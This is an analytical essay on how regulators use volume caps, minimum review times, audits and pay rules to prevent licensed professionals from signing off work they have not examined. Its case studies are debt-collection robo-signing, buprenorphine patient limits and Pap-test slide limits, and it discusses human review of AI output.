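# Volume caps, time logs, audits and pay rules as safeguards against nominal professional sign-off

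## What nominal sign-off is and what a regulator can measure

A sign-off is a licensed person's formal approval of a document, order or decision that cannot take effect without it. A structural engineer seals drawings before a city will issue a building permit, and a lawyer signs a complaint before a court will accept it. Very often a technician, a paralegal, a junior colleague or, increasingly, a computer program did the underlying work, and the sign-off is the only point at which a qualified person has to look at the result. A sign-off is nominal if a validly licensed person gives it without examining the work closely enough to catch the errors it is meant to protect the public from.

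Engineers call this plan-stamping, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) condemns it as unethical in its ethics opinion *Responsible Charge Sealing Drawings*. It became known as robo-signing when bank employees signed mortgage affidavits in bulk. Insurers' doctors who denied claims in seconds were doing much the same thing.

Regulators have tried to stop nominal sign-off by capping the number of patients or files one person may handle, setting minimum review times, requiring written reasons, auditing finished work, and forbidding employers to pay professionals by the signature. Most of these tools are older than generative AI. They matter again because many AI rules rely on a human to approve the machine's output, and software can fill that person's queue faster than a paralegal could.

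### Why legislatures want a signature

A licensed signature puts a competent person between the work and the public, and it gives the public someone to discipline or sue. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 10-0061* (2018) describes the seal as attesting that the person in charge of the work holds a licence, so a building department that cannot redo the calculations can at least check who is responsible for them. In Missouri, *Mo. Rev. Stat. § 327.411* (2026) makes licensees personally responsible for the contents of every document they seal, even when another licensee drafted it.

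A professional can remain accountable for work they did not examine. The usual example is the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency hotel walkways in Kansas City. According to *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), the engineers' design hung two walkways from the atrium roof on six continuous steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed using twelve rods and hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which effectively doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in day-to-day charge, approved the change without doing the work he later admitted was needed to confirm it. Neither he nor Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, reviewed the fabricator's drawings; a technician checked sizes and materials. The connections failed after a year of service, and more than 100 people died. Both men lost their licences, and a state appeals court held that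 Gillum's seal made him responsible for the connections "whether he in fact designs them himself or not."

Accountability worked there, but only after the deaths. The threat of losing a licence deters careless signing only to the extent that the signer expects errors to be found, and nobody found this one until the steel failed.

Professional bodies have applied much the same rule to AI. North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors holds the licensee completely responsible, however much the AI contributed (*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, 2025). In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) quotes a similar 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards. These rules assign responsibility for mistakes without making them easier to find, and Ashoo cites a growing body of research in which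 physicians frequently miss errors in AI-generated medical information.

### What would count as a real review

A review is substantive if it could change the result because the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to reject it. If any of the four is missing, the signature adds little. For example, an expert with enough time still cannot catch a forged contract she has not been shown.

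The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, come close to this definition. The regulations count a human reviewer as involved in a business's automated decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions cover skill, information and authority, but they cover time only by implication. To act against a business that gave its trained reviewers thirty seconds a case, the agency would have to argue that nobody can "analyze" anything in that time.

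Engineers disagree about whether review after the fact can count at all. Under the strict standard in NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, an engineer who reviews finished drawings without having taken part in the design has not done enough. Missouri's Supreme Court was more lenient in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E. v. Missouri Board of Architects*. Bird had not supervised the architect whose plans he took over, but he reviewed them, made the modifications the planning commission required and sealed every page. The state board tried to discipline him, but the court found that he had met his duty. The lenient view is probably the only workable one for AI output, since a reviewer usually sees the draft when it is finished. It still requires more than a signature, since Bird reviewed and changed the plans before he sealed them.

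North Carolina requires the engineer in charge to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), slides from the state's transportation department. This is a more practical test because an investigator can ask those questions.

### How a signature turns nominal

Court records seldom show the inside of a review process, but a federal judge in New Jersey described how one debt-collection law firm produced its lawsuits in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014). Creditors sent the firm account data electronically. Software and non-lawyers screened the data for deaths, bankruptcies and bad addresses, filled in a form complaint and put it in a queue. One lawyer, Ralph Gulko, approved the complaints for New Jersey. He handled 300 to 400 a day on average, and as many as 1,000 on some days. The draft appeared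 on one of his monitors and a summary of the data on the other. If they matched and he saw no red flag, he typed "GD", for good, which generated his electronic signature. On 20 October 2011 he went through 673 complaints and rejected 10. The complaint against Daniel Bock, over a credit card debt of about $8,000, was open on his screen for four seconds.

Bock sued under the federal statute that forbids debt collectors to mislead people, and won. McNulty reasoned that a lawyer's signature on a complaint is a statement to the debtor, and that it is false unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed the complaint and made a reasonable enough inquiry to form a good-faith belief that fact and law support the claim. Whether Bock owed the money did not affect whether the signature was false.

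The firm could have fallen into nominal sign-off without bad intentions. It told the court that debt collection is a competitive business and that its standard procedure was its "secret sauce". Having a lawyer read every file would have raised the cost of every suit, and mostly strangers would have benefited. Errors were also unlikely to surface. Bock asked for evidence of the debt, then settled for $3,000 on the day set for trial, so no court tested whether the firm's client owned the debt.

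Losing also cost the firm little, since Bock's damages were $1,000, the statutory maximum. An appeals court vacated the judgment in 2016 over his standing to sue, but McNulty (2017) decided to re-enter it in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*. A firm that files hundreds of suits a day can absorb a loss like that, at least while few debtors sue.

Careless sign-off is hard to detect when serious errors are rare. If 2 files in every 100 contain a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. If one in ten of those bad files ever draws a complaint, the employer hears of two problems per thousand files. A rejection rate above zero is also weak evidence of careful review, since Gulko's ten rejections may only have passed on red flags that earlier screening had raised.

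### What a regulator can see

Nobody can observe attention from outside, which economists call a problem of hidden action. People who rely on someone's effort have to reward or punish something that usually goes along with it. A regulator can count files, read logs and notes, re-examine finished work and look at pay arrangements. Each tool acts on a proxy for attention, and once a penalty attaches to that proxy, reviewers and their employers have a reason to produce it without the attention.

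| Tool | Proxy it acts on | Obvious way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Number of patients, files or cases per person | Add signers who look no harder, or put the excess under a colleague's name |
| Minimum review time or review-time log | Minutes per item | Leave the file open and do something else |
| Documentation requirement | The written record of what the reviewer examined and why | Paste in standard wording |
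| Audit sampling, back-checks and planted test cases | Errors in finished work | Take care only over items an auditor seems likely to pick |
| Ban on per-signature payment | The motive to approve quickly | Pay a salary and set a quota |

Of these proxies, audits come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but they need someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and whose time costs as much as the reviewer's. Pay rules remove a reason to hurry, but they produce no record of whether anyone slowed down.

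How good a proxy is also depends on whether people knew it would count against them. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later took action against Pressler as well. Its investigators found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. According to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*, those figures came from the firm's own software. The firm presumably had little reason to pad those records when it made them, so they are harder to doubt than a log that a regulator orders people to keep.

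### The time budget

Counts and working hours are the easiest figures to get, and together they set a hard limit:

average minutes per item ≤ working minutes ÷ number of items

A reviewer who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each, and less after lunch, phone calls and waiting for files to load.

The same figures limit how many files can have had a proper review. If a proper review takes five minutes, a reviewer can complete at most 96 in eight hours. At least 304 of the 400 files were therefore signed off after less than five minutes' review, regardless of what the reviewer was thinking or which files they were.

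The five-minute figure is the weak point, because professions rarely fix such a number. The federal appeals court in New York declined to set a minimum in an earlier debt-collection case that McNulty discusses. Extreme cases don't require one. Gulko's 673 complaints allow at most 43 seconds each in an eight-hour day, and the record showed four seconds for Bock's. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission told the appeals court in Bock's case that four seconds was too little "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). It is harder to argue that longer reviews are inadequate. When the CFPB brought its own action, American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm Over Robo Lawsuits* reported, the firm replied that the agency was applying a new reading of the law to practices that had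 been lawful at the time.

Large totals can also mislead. The CFPB alleged that fewer than a dozen lawyers at another collection firm, Forster & Garbus, filed more than 99,000 suits from 2014 through 2016. Eleven lawyers working 2,000 hours a year for three years have 66,000 hours between them, or 40 minutes a suit, minus time spent in court and on other work, so the count alone could not show nominal sign-off. The files offered better evidence. The agency alleged that the firm had documents to support only a fraction of the debts.

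An average review time also allows for triage. The reviewer with 400 files could spend six minutes on each of 40 doubtful ones and 40 seconds on each of the other 360, and still finish in eight hours. That may be sensible if doubtful files look doubtful. Farrell (2026) argues in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* that this condition fails for AI output in accounting, because the output looks excellent everywhere and the places that need scrutiny are much harder to find. If he is right, reviewers of AI work gain less from triage, and a small time budget is a bigger problem than it was when people did the drafting.

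A generous time allowance doesn't show that the reviewer was attentive, since someone given ten minutes per file could spend them on email. More time also doesn't make up for missing information. Gulko could have looked at his two screens for an hour without learning whether the firm's client owned Bock's debt, because nobody at the firm had reviewed the card agreement or the assignment of the debt. Even a very short review time doesn't always prove that the sign-off was nominal. McNulty allowed that the four seconds might have mattered less if the lawyer had already learned the relevant facts some other way.

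### Three standards of success

Saying that one of these safeguards "works" can mean that people obey the rule, that reviewers behave differently because of it, or that fewer errors reach the public. Compliance is the easiest of these to measure, so regulators and employers tend to know most about it, but it can be nearly complete while just as many errors reach the public as before.

Nurses' double-checks of medicines show how much the three can differ. Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify certain doses before they are given. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses carried out a complete one for 93.5% of them, which is a success if the measure is obedience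 to the rules.

But only 36 of the checks, 1.0% of the required total, were independent. Almost all the others were what the researchers call primed checks, in which the first nurse had shared information that could sway the second. So the rule brought two nurses to the bedside but rarely produced an independent second opinion. Errors did not fall measurably either. Where the rules required a check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check as without one, and the confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21 is compatible with a useful benefit or a small harm. The 36 independent checks are too few to show how well independent checking works.

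The checks were not quick. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, which would satisfy most minimum-time rules.

By contrast, errors in the study were less likely when nurses chose to double-check. The rules left double-checking optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416. The odds of an error for those 416 were 0.71 times the odds for the rest, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second look has a particular doubt, and the colleague takes it seriously. The doses or the nurses may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. A 2026 systematic review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, lists low perceived need, interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip or skimp on the check.

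The three standards also help in interpreting enforcement settlements. Under the settlement the CFPB proposed for Forster & Garbus, the firm could not file a suit unless it held specified documents about the debt and certified that a lawyer named on the complaint had reviewed them. A hurried lawyer can sign the certificate as quickly as the complaint. The document requirement is more reliable because an investigator can check the files for the documents. Finding out whether fewer people were sued over debts they did not owe would require checking the debts in a sample of suits.

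## The patient limit on buprenorphine prescribers and its repeal

For two decades, US law capped the number of patients a doctor could treat at one time with buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. Congress abolished the cap in December 2022. Pharmacy records cover the years before and after, so researchers could estimate how many prescribers had been close to the limit and see what happened after the repeal.

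Buprenorphine is itself an opioid, and patients often take it daily for months or years. It lowers the risk of a fatal overdose, but patients can sell their tablets or give them away, which regulators call diversion. A pharmacist cannot dispense the drug without a prescription, so the prescription is a sign-off. The prescriber is supposed to check whether the patient is taking the medicine, whether it is working and what other help the patient needs. A doctor who renews prescriptions without checking these things has given a nominal sign-off.

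### The waiver and its three limits

Federal law had long required anyone who treated addiction with narcotic drugs to register separately as a treatment programme, and methadone patients still have to attend such a programme. The Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000 let doctors prescribe some less tightly controlled drugs from their own offices under a waiver, later known as the X-waiver. *Medication Assisted Treatment for Opioid Use Disorders* (2016), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the conditions. A physician needed a medical licence, registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), special training and the ability to refer patients for counselling. After notifying HHS, the physician could treat up to 30 patients at once.

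At first, the 30-patient limit applied to a whole practice, however many doctors worked there (American Medical News, 2007). *Public Law 109–56* (2005) ended the practice-wide limit. From 2006, a doctor with a year's experience could file a second notification and treat up to 100 patients.

The 2016 rule raised the top limit to 275 patients. To qualify, a doctor had to have spent a year at the 100 limit and either hold a credential in addiction medicine or addiction psychiatry or work in a "qualified practice setting". Such a practice had to provide emergency cover when closed, arrange case management, take part in the state's database of controlled prescriptions and be able to accept insurance. Doctors at this level also had to follow national treatment guidelines and a plan for preventing diversion, according to SMI Adviser, an information service for clinicians. A separate 2016 law let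 nurse practitioners and physician assistants apply for waivers, starting at 30 patients.

HHS had first proposed a limit of 200 patients, which it called a conservative estimate of how many one physician could treat well. Some commenters wanted 500 or no limit. HHS then looked at registered opioid treatment clinics, which could manage 262 to 334 patients on average according to 2013 survey data, and chose a number near the bottom of that range because doctors' offices are less structured. The comparison is loose because HHS applied a caseload for whole clinics to a single doctor. HHS also didn't use any measurement of the caseload at which care begins to suffer.

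### What a count of patients could control

HHS wanted the rule to protect the quality of care and limit diversion. Both depend on what happens between doctor and patient, and a headcount is a rough proxy for that. Two doctors who each treat 275 buprenorphine patients comply equally with the limit. If one works 160 hours a month and treats no one else, that doctor has about 35 minutes a month for each patient, while a doctor who holds one four-hour session a week for them has about three and a half minutes for each.

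The limit capped how many patients a doctor could have under treatment at one time. Unlike the daily limit on Pap slides in laboratories, it did not restrict how many people the doctor saw in a day. One commenter asked HHS to require doctors at the higher limit to see each patient at least monthly, but HHS did not adopt the idea. Another proposed tying the limit to the share of a practice devoted to addiction treatment, which might have dealt with part of the problem. HHS kept a flat number per practitioner, saying it could monitor and enforce one.

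The counting rule prevented one form of evasion. A patient counted towards the limit of whoever had written the current prescription until that prescription ran out. A colleague who wrote a prescription while covering for a holiday therefore had to count the patient towards her own limit for that period, but not if she was only available for advice.

A practice could still easily treat more patients by adding prescribers. HHS attached conditions to the practice setting partly because it worried about group practices whose sole purpose was to pool their members' limits and maximise revenue without offering a full range of services. Those conditions did not apply below the 275-patient level, so ten doctors with 100-patient waivers could lawfully treat 1,000 people from one office.

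Some prescribing may also have taken place outside the waiver system. Thomas, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *Prescribing Patterns of Buprenorphine Waivered Physicians*, examined prescriptions in Ohio, California and Maine from 2010 to 2015 and attributed about a quarter of treatment episodes to prescribers without a waiver. Poor matching between databases could explain some of these episodes, as could prescribers violating the waiver requirement.

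### Whether the limit was binding

A cap is binding if some people would exceed it without the rule, so the typical prescriber's caseload doesn't show whether a cap binds. Suppose ten doctors would like to treat 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 40, 70, 150 and 300 patients. A cap of 100 has no effect on the first eight, and the median stays at 16. But the total number of patients falls from 610 to 360, because the two busiest doctors, who would have treated 450 of them, are limited to 100 each.

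Duncan, Anderman and colleagues (2020), in *Monthly Patient Volumes of Buprenorphine-Waivered Clinicians in the US*, matched federal waiver lists to pharmacy data for April 2017 to January 2019 to estimate how many patients each clinician treated per month. The caseload figures below cover only clinicians who wrote at least one prescription in that period.

| Patient limit | Clinicians with a waiver | Share who prescribed | Median caseload | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
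|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42,508 | 38.9% | 3.4 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 8,923 | 84.1% | 23.9 | 55.4 | 99.6 |
| 275 | 4,507 | 98.0% | 101.5 | 171.5 | 257.3 |

The patient limit seems to have mattered little to most clinicians with a waiver, but it may have constrained the busiest ones. Half of those with a waiver prescribed nothing, and the median prescriber in the lowest tier treated about a tenth of the patients allowed. The last column shows that one in ten active prescribers in the 100-patient tier, or about 750 people, had roughly 100 or more patients. In the top tier, about 440 clinicians had at least 257.

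Prescribers can be close to a limit without being held back by it, and the caseloads are estimates, because the researchers knew only the month of each prescription. Caseloads under the higher limit are better evidence. The median in the 275-patient tier was 101.5, so just over half of these prescribers were treating more patients than the law had allowed any waivered doctor before August 2016.

The percentiles also give a minimum for the amount of extra treatment. Even if every clinician had only the caseload at the bottom of their band, the top tier would have had about 118,000 patients above the old limit of 100 per prescriber. HHS had estimated that the change might reach 70,000 more people, according to The DO's *HHS raises patient limit physicians can treat for opioid use disorders* (2016). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Duncan and colleagues counted a patient once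 for every clinician who treated them, and some of these patients would have found another doctor under the old limit.

The busiest prescribers matter because they provide most of the treatment. *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers* (Schuler, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the top 17% of prescribers accounted for over 80% of the buprenorphine dispensed in 2018. In the paper's own data, prescribers who averaged fewer than 30 patients a month typically had just one.

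Studies of waiver numbers also link higher patient limits to greater buprenorphine use. In *Where Is Buprenorphine Dispensed to Treat Opioid Use Disorders*, which covers 2004 to 2011, states dispensed more buprenorphine as they gained doctors with 100-patient waivers, while growth in 30-patient waivers made no significant difference. *Association of Buprenorphine-Waivered Physician Supply With Buprenorphine Treatment Use* linked two more doctors with 100-patient waivers per million residents to 5.6% more buprenorphine prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither study can rule out that doctors sought higher limits where demand was already growing.

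### What happened after repeal

The law of 29 December 2022 removed the waiver, the notification and the patient limits. DEA's *Implementation of the Substance Use-Disorder Prevention that Promotes Opioid Recovery and Treatment* (2026) confirms that no federal limit on patient numbers remains. But since June 2023, nearly every clinician who registers or renews a registration to prescribe controlled drugs has had to meet a one-time training requirement, whether or not they treat addiction.

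Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues reported on buprenorphine prescribing in 2022 and 2023 in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The number of clinicians who prescribed the drug in a given month rose from 42,158 in December 2022 to 53,635 a year later, a gain of about 11,500 (Gotkine, 2024, *Elimination of Buprenorphine Waiver Had Moderate Effect*). The count had already grown by about 3,500 during 2022, so repeal sped up an existing rise. The number of patients stayed close to its 2022 level of between 810,000 and 830,000 a month (University of Michigan, *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*). About 5,200 more patients than expected started treatment in January 2023, but there was no sustained acceleration afterwards.

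These totals imply that the average caseload fell from about 20 patients per prescriber to between 15 and 16. A later study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* also found more prescribers after repeal, with fewer patients and prescriptions each, according to This Week in Addiction Medicine's *Prescriber-Level Changes in Buprenorphine Dispensing in the USA* (2025).

Thousands of new prescribers with one or two patients each would lower the average even if every established prescriber kept the same caseload, so the average doesn't show that large practices shrank. Because the total was flat, any large expansion by the busiest prescribers in 2023 must have come mostly from patients whom other clinicians would have treated. The most useful figure would be the number of clinicians who went past 275 patients after repeal, but Schuler and colleagues, who study this group, had no data from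 that period.

Other evidence on total treatment is mixed. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in the level or trend of monthly prescriptions after the waiver ended. *Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination* (2026), using a large set of electronic health records, found that buprenorphine initiation after a new diagnosis of opioid addiction increased by 14%. Both results could be right, because new diagnoses fell by 2% in those records, and a rise in the number of people starting treatment adds little to total treatment if many soon stop.

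Qian Luo and Clese Erikson had doubted from the start that repeal would do much for access. In a 2023 letter to *JAMA*, they reported that only one in three clinicians with a waiver was prescribing any buprenorphine as of May 2021 (George Washington University, *Few Waivered Clinicians Prescribed Buprenorphine*, 2023). Since most clinicians with permission weren't using it, extending permission to everyone else was unlikely to change much. Chua's team suggested stigma and overburdened clinics as reasons. In Michigan, the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after a programme offering prescribers free consultations and training reached a county.

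### Separating the cap from the training

The 2022 law changed several rules at once, so its results can't show the effect of the cap alone. Two earlier reforms changed those rules more or less separately.

In April 2021 HHS waived the training requirement for clinicians who treated no more than 30 patients, but left the patient limits in place. ASPE, the department's policy research office, estimated that this added 5,830 waivered clinicians by the end of the year, who could legally treat up to 174,900 patients. It found that the number of people filling prescriptions did not grow any faster. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* reports a similar pattern in 33 communities across four states. Waivers increased in three of the states, but the numbers of active prescribers and patients generally did not. Training may even help, since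 *Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment* reports higher dispensing in places that required more education than the federal waiver did.

The 2016 rule did roughly the reverse by raising the limit for doctors who had already trained. Recovery Research Institute's *Recent federal policy changes associated with expansion of buprenorphine prescribing* describes a study of California counties through 2018. Each additional 275-patient waiver in a county was associated with 4.1% more buprenorphine patients, compared with 1.4% for each new waiver held by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These county-level correlations can mislead because other programmes to expand treatment were running at the same time.

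The 100-patient limit seems to have held back treatment more than the training requirement did. Repeal then did little to raise patient numbers, perhaps because the 2016 increase had already allowed most doctors who wanted large caseloads to take them on. Some who wanted more than 100 patients still couldn't qualify for the 275-patient limit. Commenters told the DEA that primary care doctors in the worst-affected areas often lacked the extra credentials.

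### Whether the limit made care more substantive

Nobody appears to have measured whether the patient limit affected the length and frequency of visits, how long patients stayed in treatment, or whether their tablets reached other people. The research on the waiver is almost entirely about how many clinicians prescribed and how many patients they had. A direct test would compare these outcomes for patients of doctors near the limit and patients of similar doctors well below it, or for the busiest doctors' patients before and after a change in the limit.

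The California study provides the closest evidence on outcomes. It found no change in opioid-related deaths, emergency visits or hospital stays associated with the new waivers, so larger caseloads did no harm that was visible in county statistics. But those statistics would not show whether each patient received less attention, and two years may have been too short for effects on deaths to appear.

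Retention is a more sensitive measure, because patients who stop early are more likely to return to opioid use. *Treatment setting and buprenorphine discontinuation* found low long-term retention in specialist facilities, psychiatry and primary care, though it was slightly higher in psychiatry. It compared clinic types rather than caseloads, so it can't show whether patients of busier prescribers are more likely to stop treatment.

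In interviews for *Strategies for improving treatment retention for buprenorphine/naloxone for opioid use disorder*, some prescribers wondered whether a high volume made it harder to manage patients who were struggling to stay in treatment, but most thought they could handle more patients than the old rules allowed. In focus groups, they agreed that a uniform limit was wrong because the right number depends on a prescriber's support systems. This is plausible, but people are poor judges of their own overload, and the prescribers had a stake in the answer. In *Prescribers’ satisfaction with delivering medications for opioid use disorder*, clinicians with more buprenorphine patients were more satisfied with the work, either because practice had made them better at it or because those who liked it had taken on more patients.

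State rules about the content of care may have affected how many patients each prescriber treated. Schuler and colleagues compared states from 2009 to 2018 and found that the share of prescribers with at least 30 patients rose by 3 to 5 percentage points after a state made counselling compulsory for buprenorphine patients. Small prescribers without referral arrangements may have found this requirement daunting, while large practices already had counsellors. The rise began the year before these laws took effect, so it is harder to attribute to them. After states required clinicians to check the prescription database before prescribing, the share fell, by 4.1 percentage points in the third year. These results do not show whether patients got better care.

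Very large caseloads seem most likely to cause trouble in telehealth. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* explains that since 2020 the DEA has let clinicians prescribe buprenorphine by video or phone without first meeting the patient in person. A prescriber therefore no longer needs a large local population to build a large practice, and repeal then removed the limit on patient numbers. Good evidence also seems to be missing on how well the busiest telehealth prescribers care for their patients and how much of their buprenorphine is diverted to other people.

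### The arguments for and against

The argument for a cap is based on the fact that prescribing takes less time than following a patient. When the DEA asked for comments on an earlier loosening of the limits, some people warned that patients would be overlooked and that employers might press doctors to take on more patients than they could manage. Others had warned HHS in 2016 about clinics owned by non-physicians and staffed with part-time, newly waivered doctors. A cap gives a doctor in such a clinic a lawful reason to refuse patients beyond the limit, and an inspector can check compliance from pharmacy records without assessing the quality of care.

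Critics replied that the law had singled out the wrong drug. Commenters pointed out to HHS that doctors faced no comparable limit when they prescribed opioids for pain. Participants in a 2018 conference argued that buprenorphine was no more complicated or dangerous than treatments that primary care doctors routinely provide (*Closing the gaps in opioid use disorder research, policy and practice*). Patients turned away by a full practice also might not have found another one to treat them. Fewer than 30% of people with opioid addiction receive medication for it, according to Schuler and colleagues.

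Some critics go further and argue that the cap caused deaths. It probably did, at least before 2016. Buprenorphine reduces overdose deaths among people who take it, many doctors took on more than 100 patients as soon as they could, and the extra patients would probably not all have found treatment elsewhere. But this is an inference from the drug's effect on individuals, and the California researchers found no fall in deaths after the limit rose. The claim is weaker for the limit of 275, since patient numbers stayed flat in the year after Congress removed it.

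## Slide limits for Pap test screeners and their extension to AI

The federal limit for people who read Pap tests counts slides and hours together, whereas the buprenorphine limit counted patients but not doctors' hours. Laboratories must also recheck some of the Pap test results. Since 2003 the limit has had to cover slides on which software has already picked out the cells worth looking at, so regulators had to decide how much of a reviewer's daily allowance a machine-assisted review should use.

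A Pap test looks for abnormal cells that could turn into cervical cancer. A doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and a cytotechnologist, or screener, examines them on a glass slide under a microscope. If the screener sees anything suspicious, a pathologist reviews the slide. Otherwise the laboratory normally reports the test as negative without further review. The screener's "negative" is in effect a sign-off, and a careless one is hard to spot because most women have normal results. In the trial of the first imaging device, only 7.3% of slides were abnormal.

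### Pay per slide and the 1988 law

In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation by Walt Bogdanich headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush". It described several women harmed by missed abnormalities, and some of the laboratories involved had workloads of around 200 slides a day or more (Birdsong, 2012, *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*). Bogdanich's series on faulty laboratory testing won a Pulitzer Prize.

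Pay and quotas contributed to the problem by rewarding speed. In an interview for Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalled that before 1988 some screeners earned a fee per case and others had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Low prices also left laboratories little money to spend on careful reading. Some charged as little as $1 per smear to win orders for more profitable tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*.

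California already had a limit, but per-slide pay undermined it. The law barred laboratories from requiring a screener to read more than 75 slides a day, but screeners could volunteer to read more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* (May 1988), many laboratories paid by the slide and let screeners volunteer. Other screeners took second jobs. The president of the state's association of cytotechnologists estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area each read 150 to 250 slides a day across two laboratories. One laboratory rechecked 10% of the slides it had passed as normal and found that 5% to 6% of those were misdiagnosed.

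Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. By 1990 the *Los Angeles Times* was reporting a federal limit of 80 slides a day, but the final rule, published in February 1992, set it at 100. Birdsong, who spoke for a consortium of professional societies, told a federal advisory committee that a limit was clearly needed but that there were no robust data to base one on. The FDA official Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, attributed the 100-slide limit to expert consensus.

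### What the rule requires

A screener may examine at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, counting work for every employer. This deals with second jobs, and it applies whether the screener volunteers or the laboratory insists. The full 100 is available only to someone who spends at least eight hours examining slides. For a shorter day the limit shrinks in proportion:

maximum slides = 100 × hours spent examining slides ÷ 8

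Someone who screens for four hours can therefore read 50 slides. The rule caps volume and also sets a minimum average review time of 4.8 minutes per slide (480 minutes divided by 100 slides). It also weakens the incentive to read faster under per-slide pay, because a screener who reads more than 12.5 slides an hour breaks the rule however few slides she reads that day.

The 100-slide figure is an absolute maximum, and the regulation forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. Each laboratory's technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must set a personal limit for every screener and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor bases the limit on a recheck of 10% of the cases the screener called negative and on how often the two agree about abnormal ones. Under federal guidance, one limit for the whole laboratory does not satisfy this requirement. The laboratory must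 also record how many slides each person examined in each 24-hour period and how many hours that person spent on them.

The 10% recheck matters because a pathologist would otherwise never see negative results. Laboratories can use it to identify a screener who is performing badly, but it protects few individual patients. If the laboratory chooses slides at random and the second reader catches 30% of the missed abnormalities in them, an estimate from the cytology literature, the recheck will catch about 3% of all misses.

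The personal limits appear to add little to the legal maximum of 100 slides. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton he thought 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to that maximum. Perhaps most screeners can read 100 slides well, but Bredt also knew laboratory directors who thought 100 was too many for anybody. If supervisors write "100" on every form by default, the assessment meant to prevent careless screening has itself become a nominal sign-off.

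Laboratories were also bad at noticing violations. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch a screener who had read too many slides. During inspections he would divide slides by hours and find an excess, and the laboratory would be surprised. Most had checked that nobody read more than 100 slides in a day but had not adjusted the limit for short days. According to Moriarty, screeners who work a full day typically examine slides for 6.5 or seven hours, which lowers the limit to between 81 and 88. When a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen all of that day's slides before it can pass inspection. This penalty is sensible because it repairs some of the possible harm and requires at least as much labour as the laboratory saved.

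Hours are easier to falsify than slide counts. A laboratory's own reports show how many slides it processed, but an inspector may have only the screener's word for whether she spent six or eight hours at the microscope. Inspections may also have been rare in the early years. A 1994 ABC News investigation found that laboratories were still pushing screeners to read too fast and that most states were not checking compliance, according to a summary by IRE (1994), an organisation of investigative journalists.

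Moriarty nevertheless believes that workload limits are one of the main reasons the quality of Pap screening has improved since 1988, and that they helped much more than the skills tests screeners must take. She may be right, given how extreme the earlier workloads were. But the limits were introduced alongside other changes, including reviews of past slides, so we cannot tell from the overall improvement how much the limits contributed.

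### How software changed the count

The 100-slide limit was based on a person searching the whole slide. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and directs the screener to 22 fields of view, the small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If all 22 look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If any looks abnormal, the screener has to examine the whole slide, called a full manual review. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day on this system. The FocalPoint GS, a rival device approved in 2008, showed 10 fields and had a limit of 170 slides a day.

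No screener in the trials had to sustain those workloads for a full day. Faison (2012) explained for the FDA in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* that the analysts took hourly rates near the top of the observed range and multiplied them by eight, without allowing for breaks. One screener in the ThinPrep trial had an official average of 230 slides a day but worked an average of only 4.5 hours. The analysts also excluded data from the workload calculation when a screener's accuracy fell. This kept careless work from raising the limit, but it also removed observations that could have shown the workload at which accuracy begins to fall.

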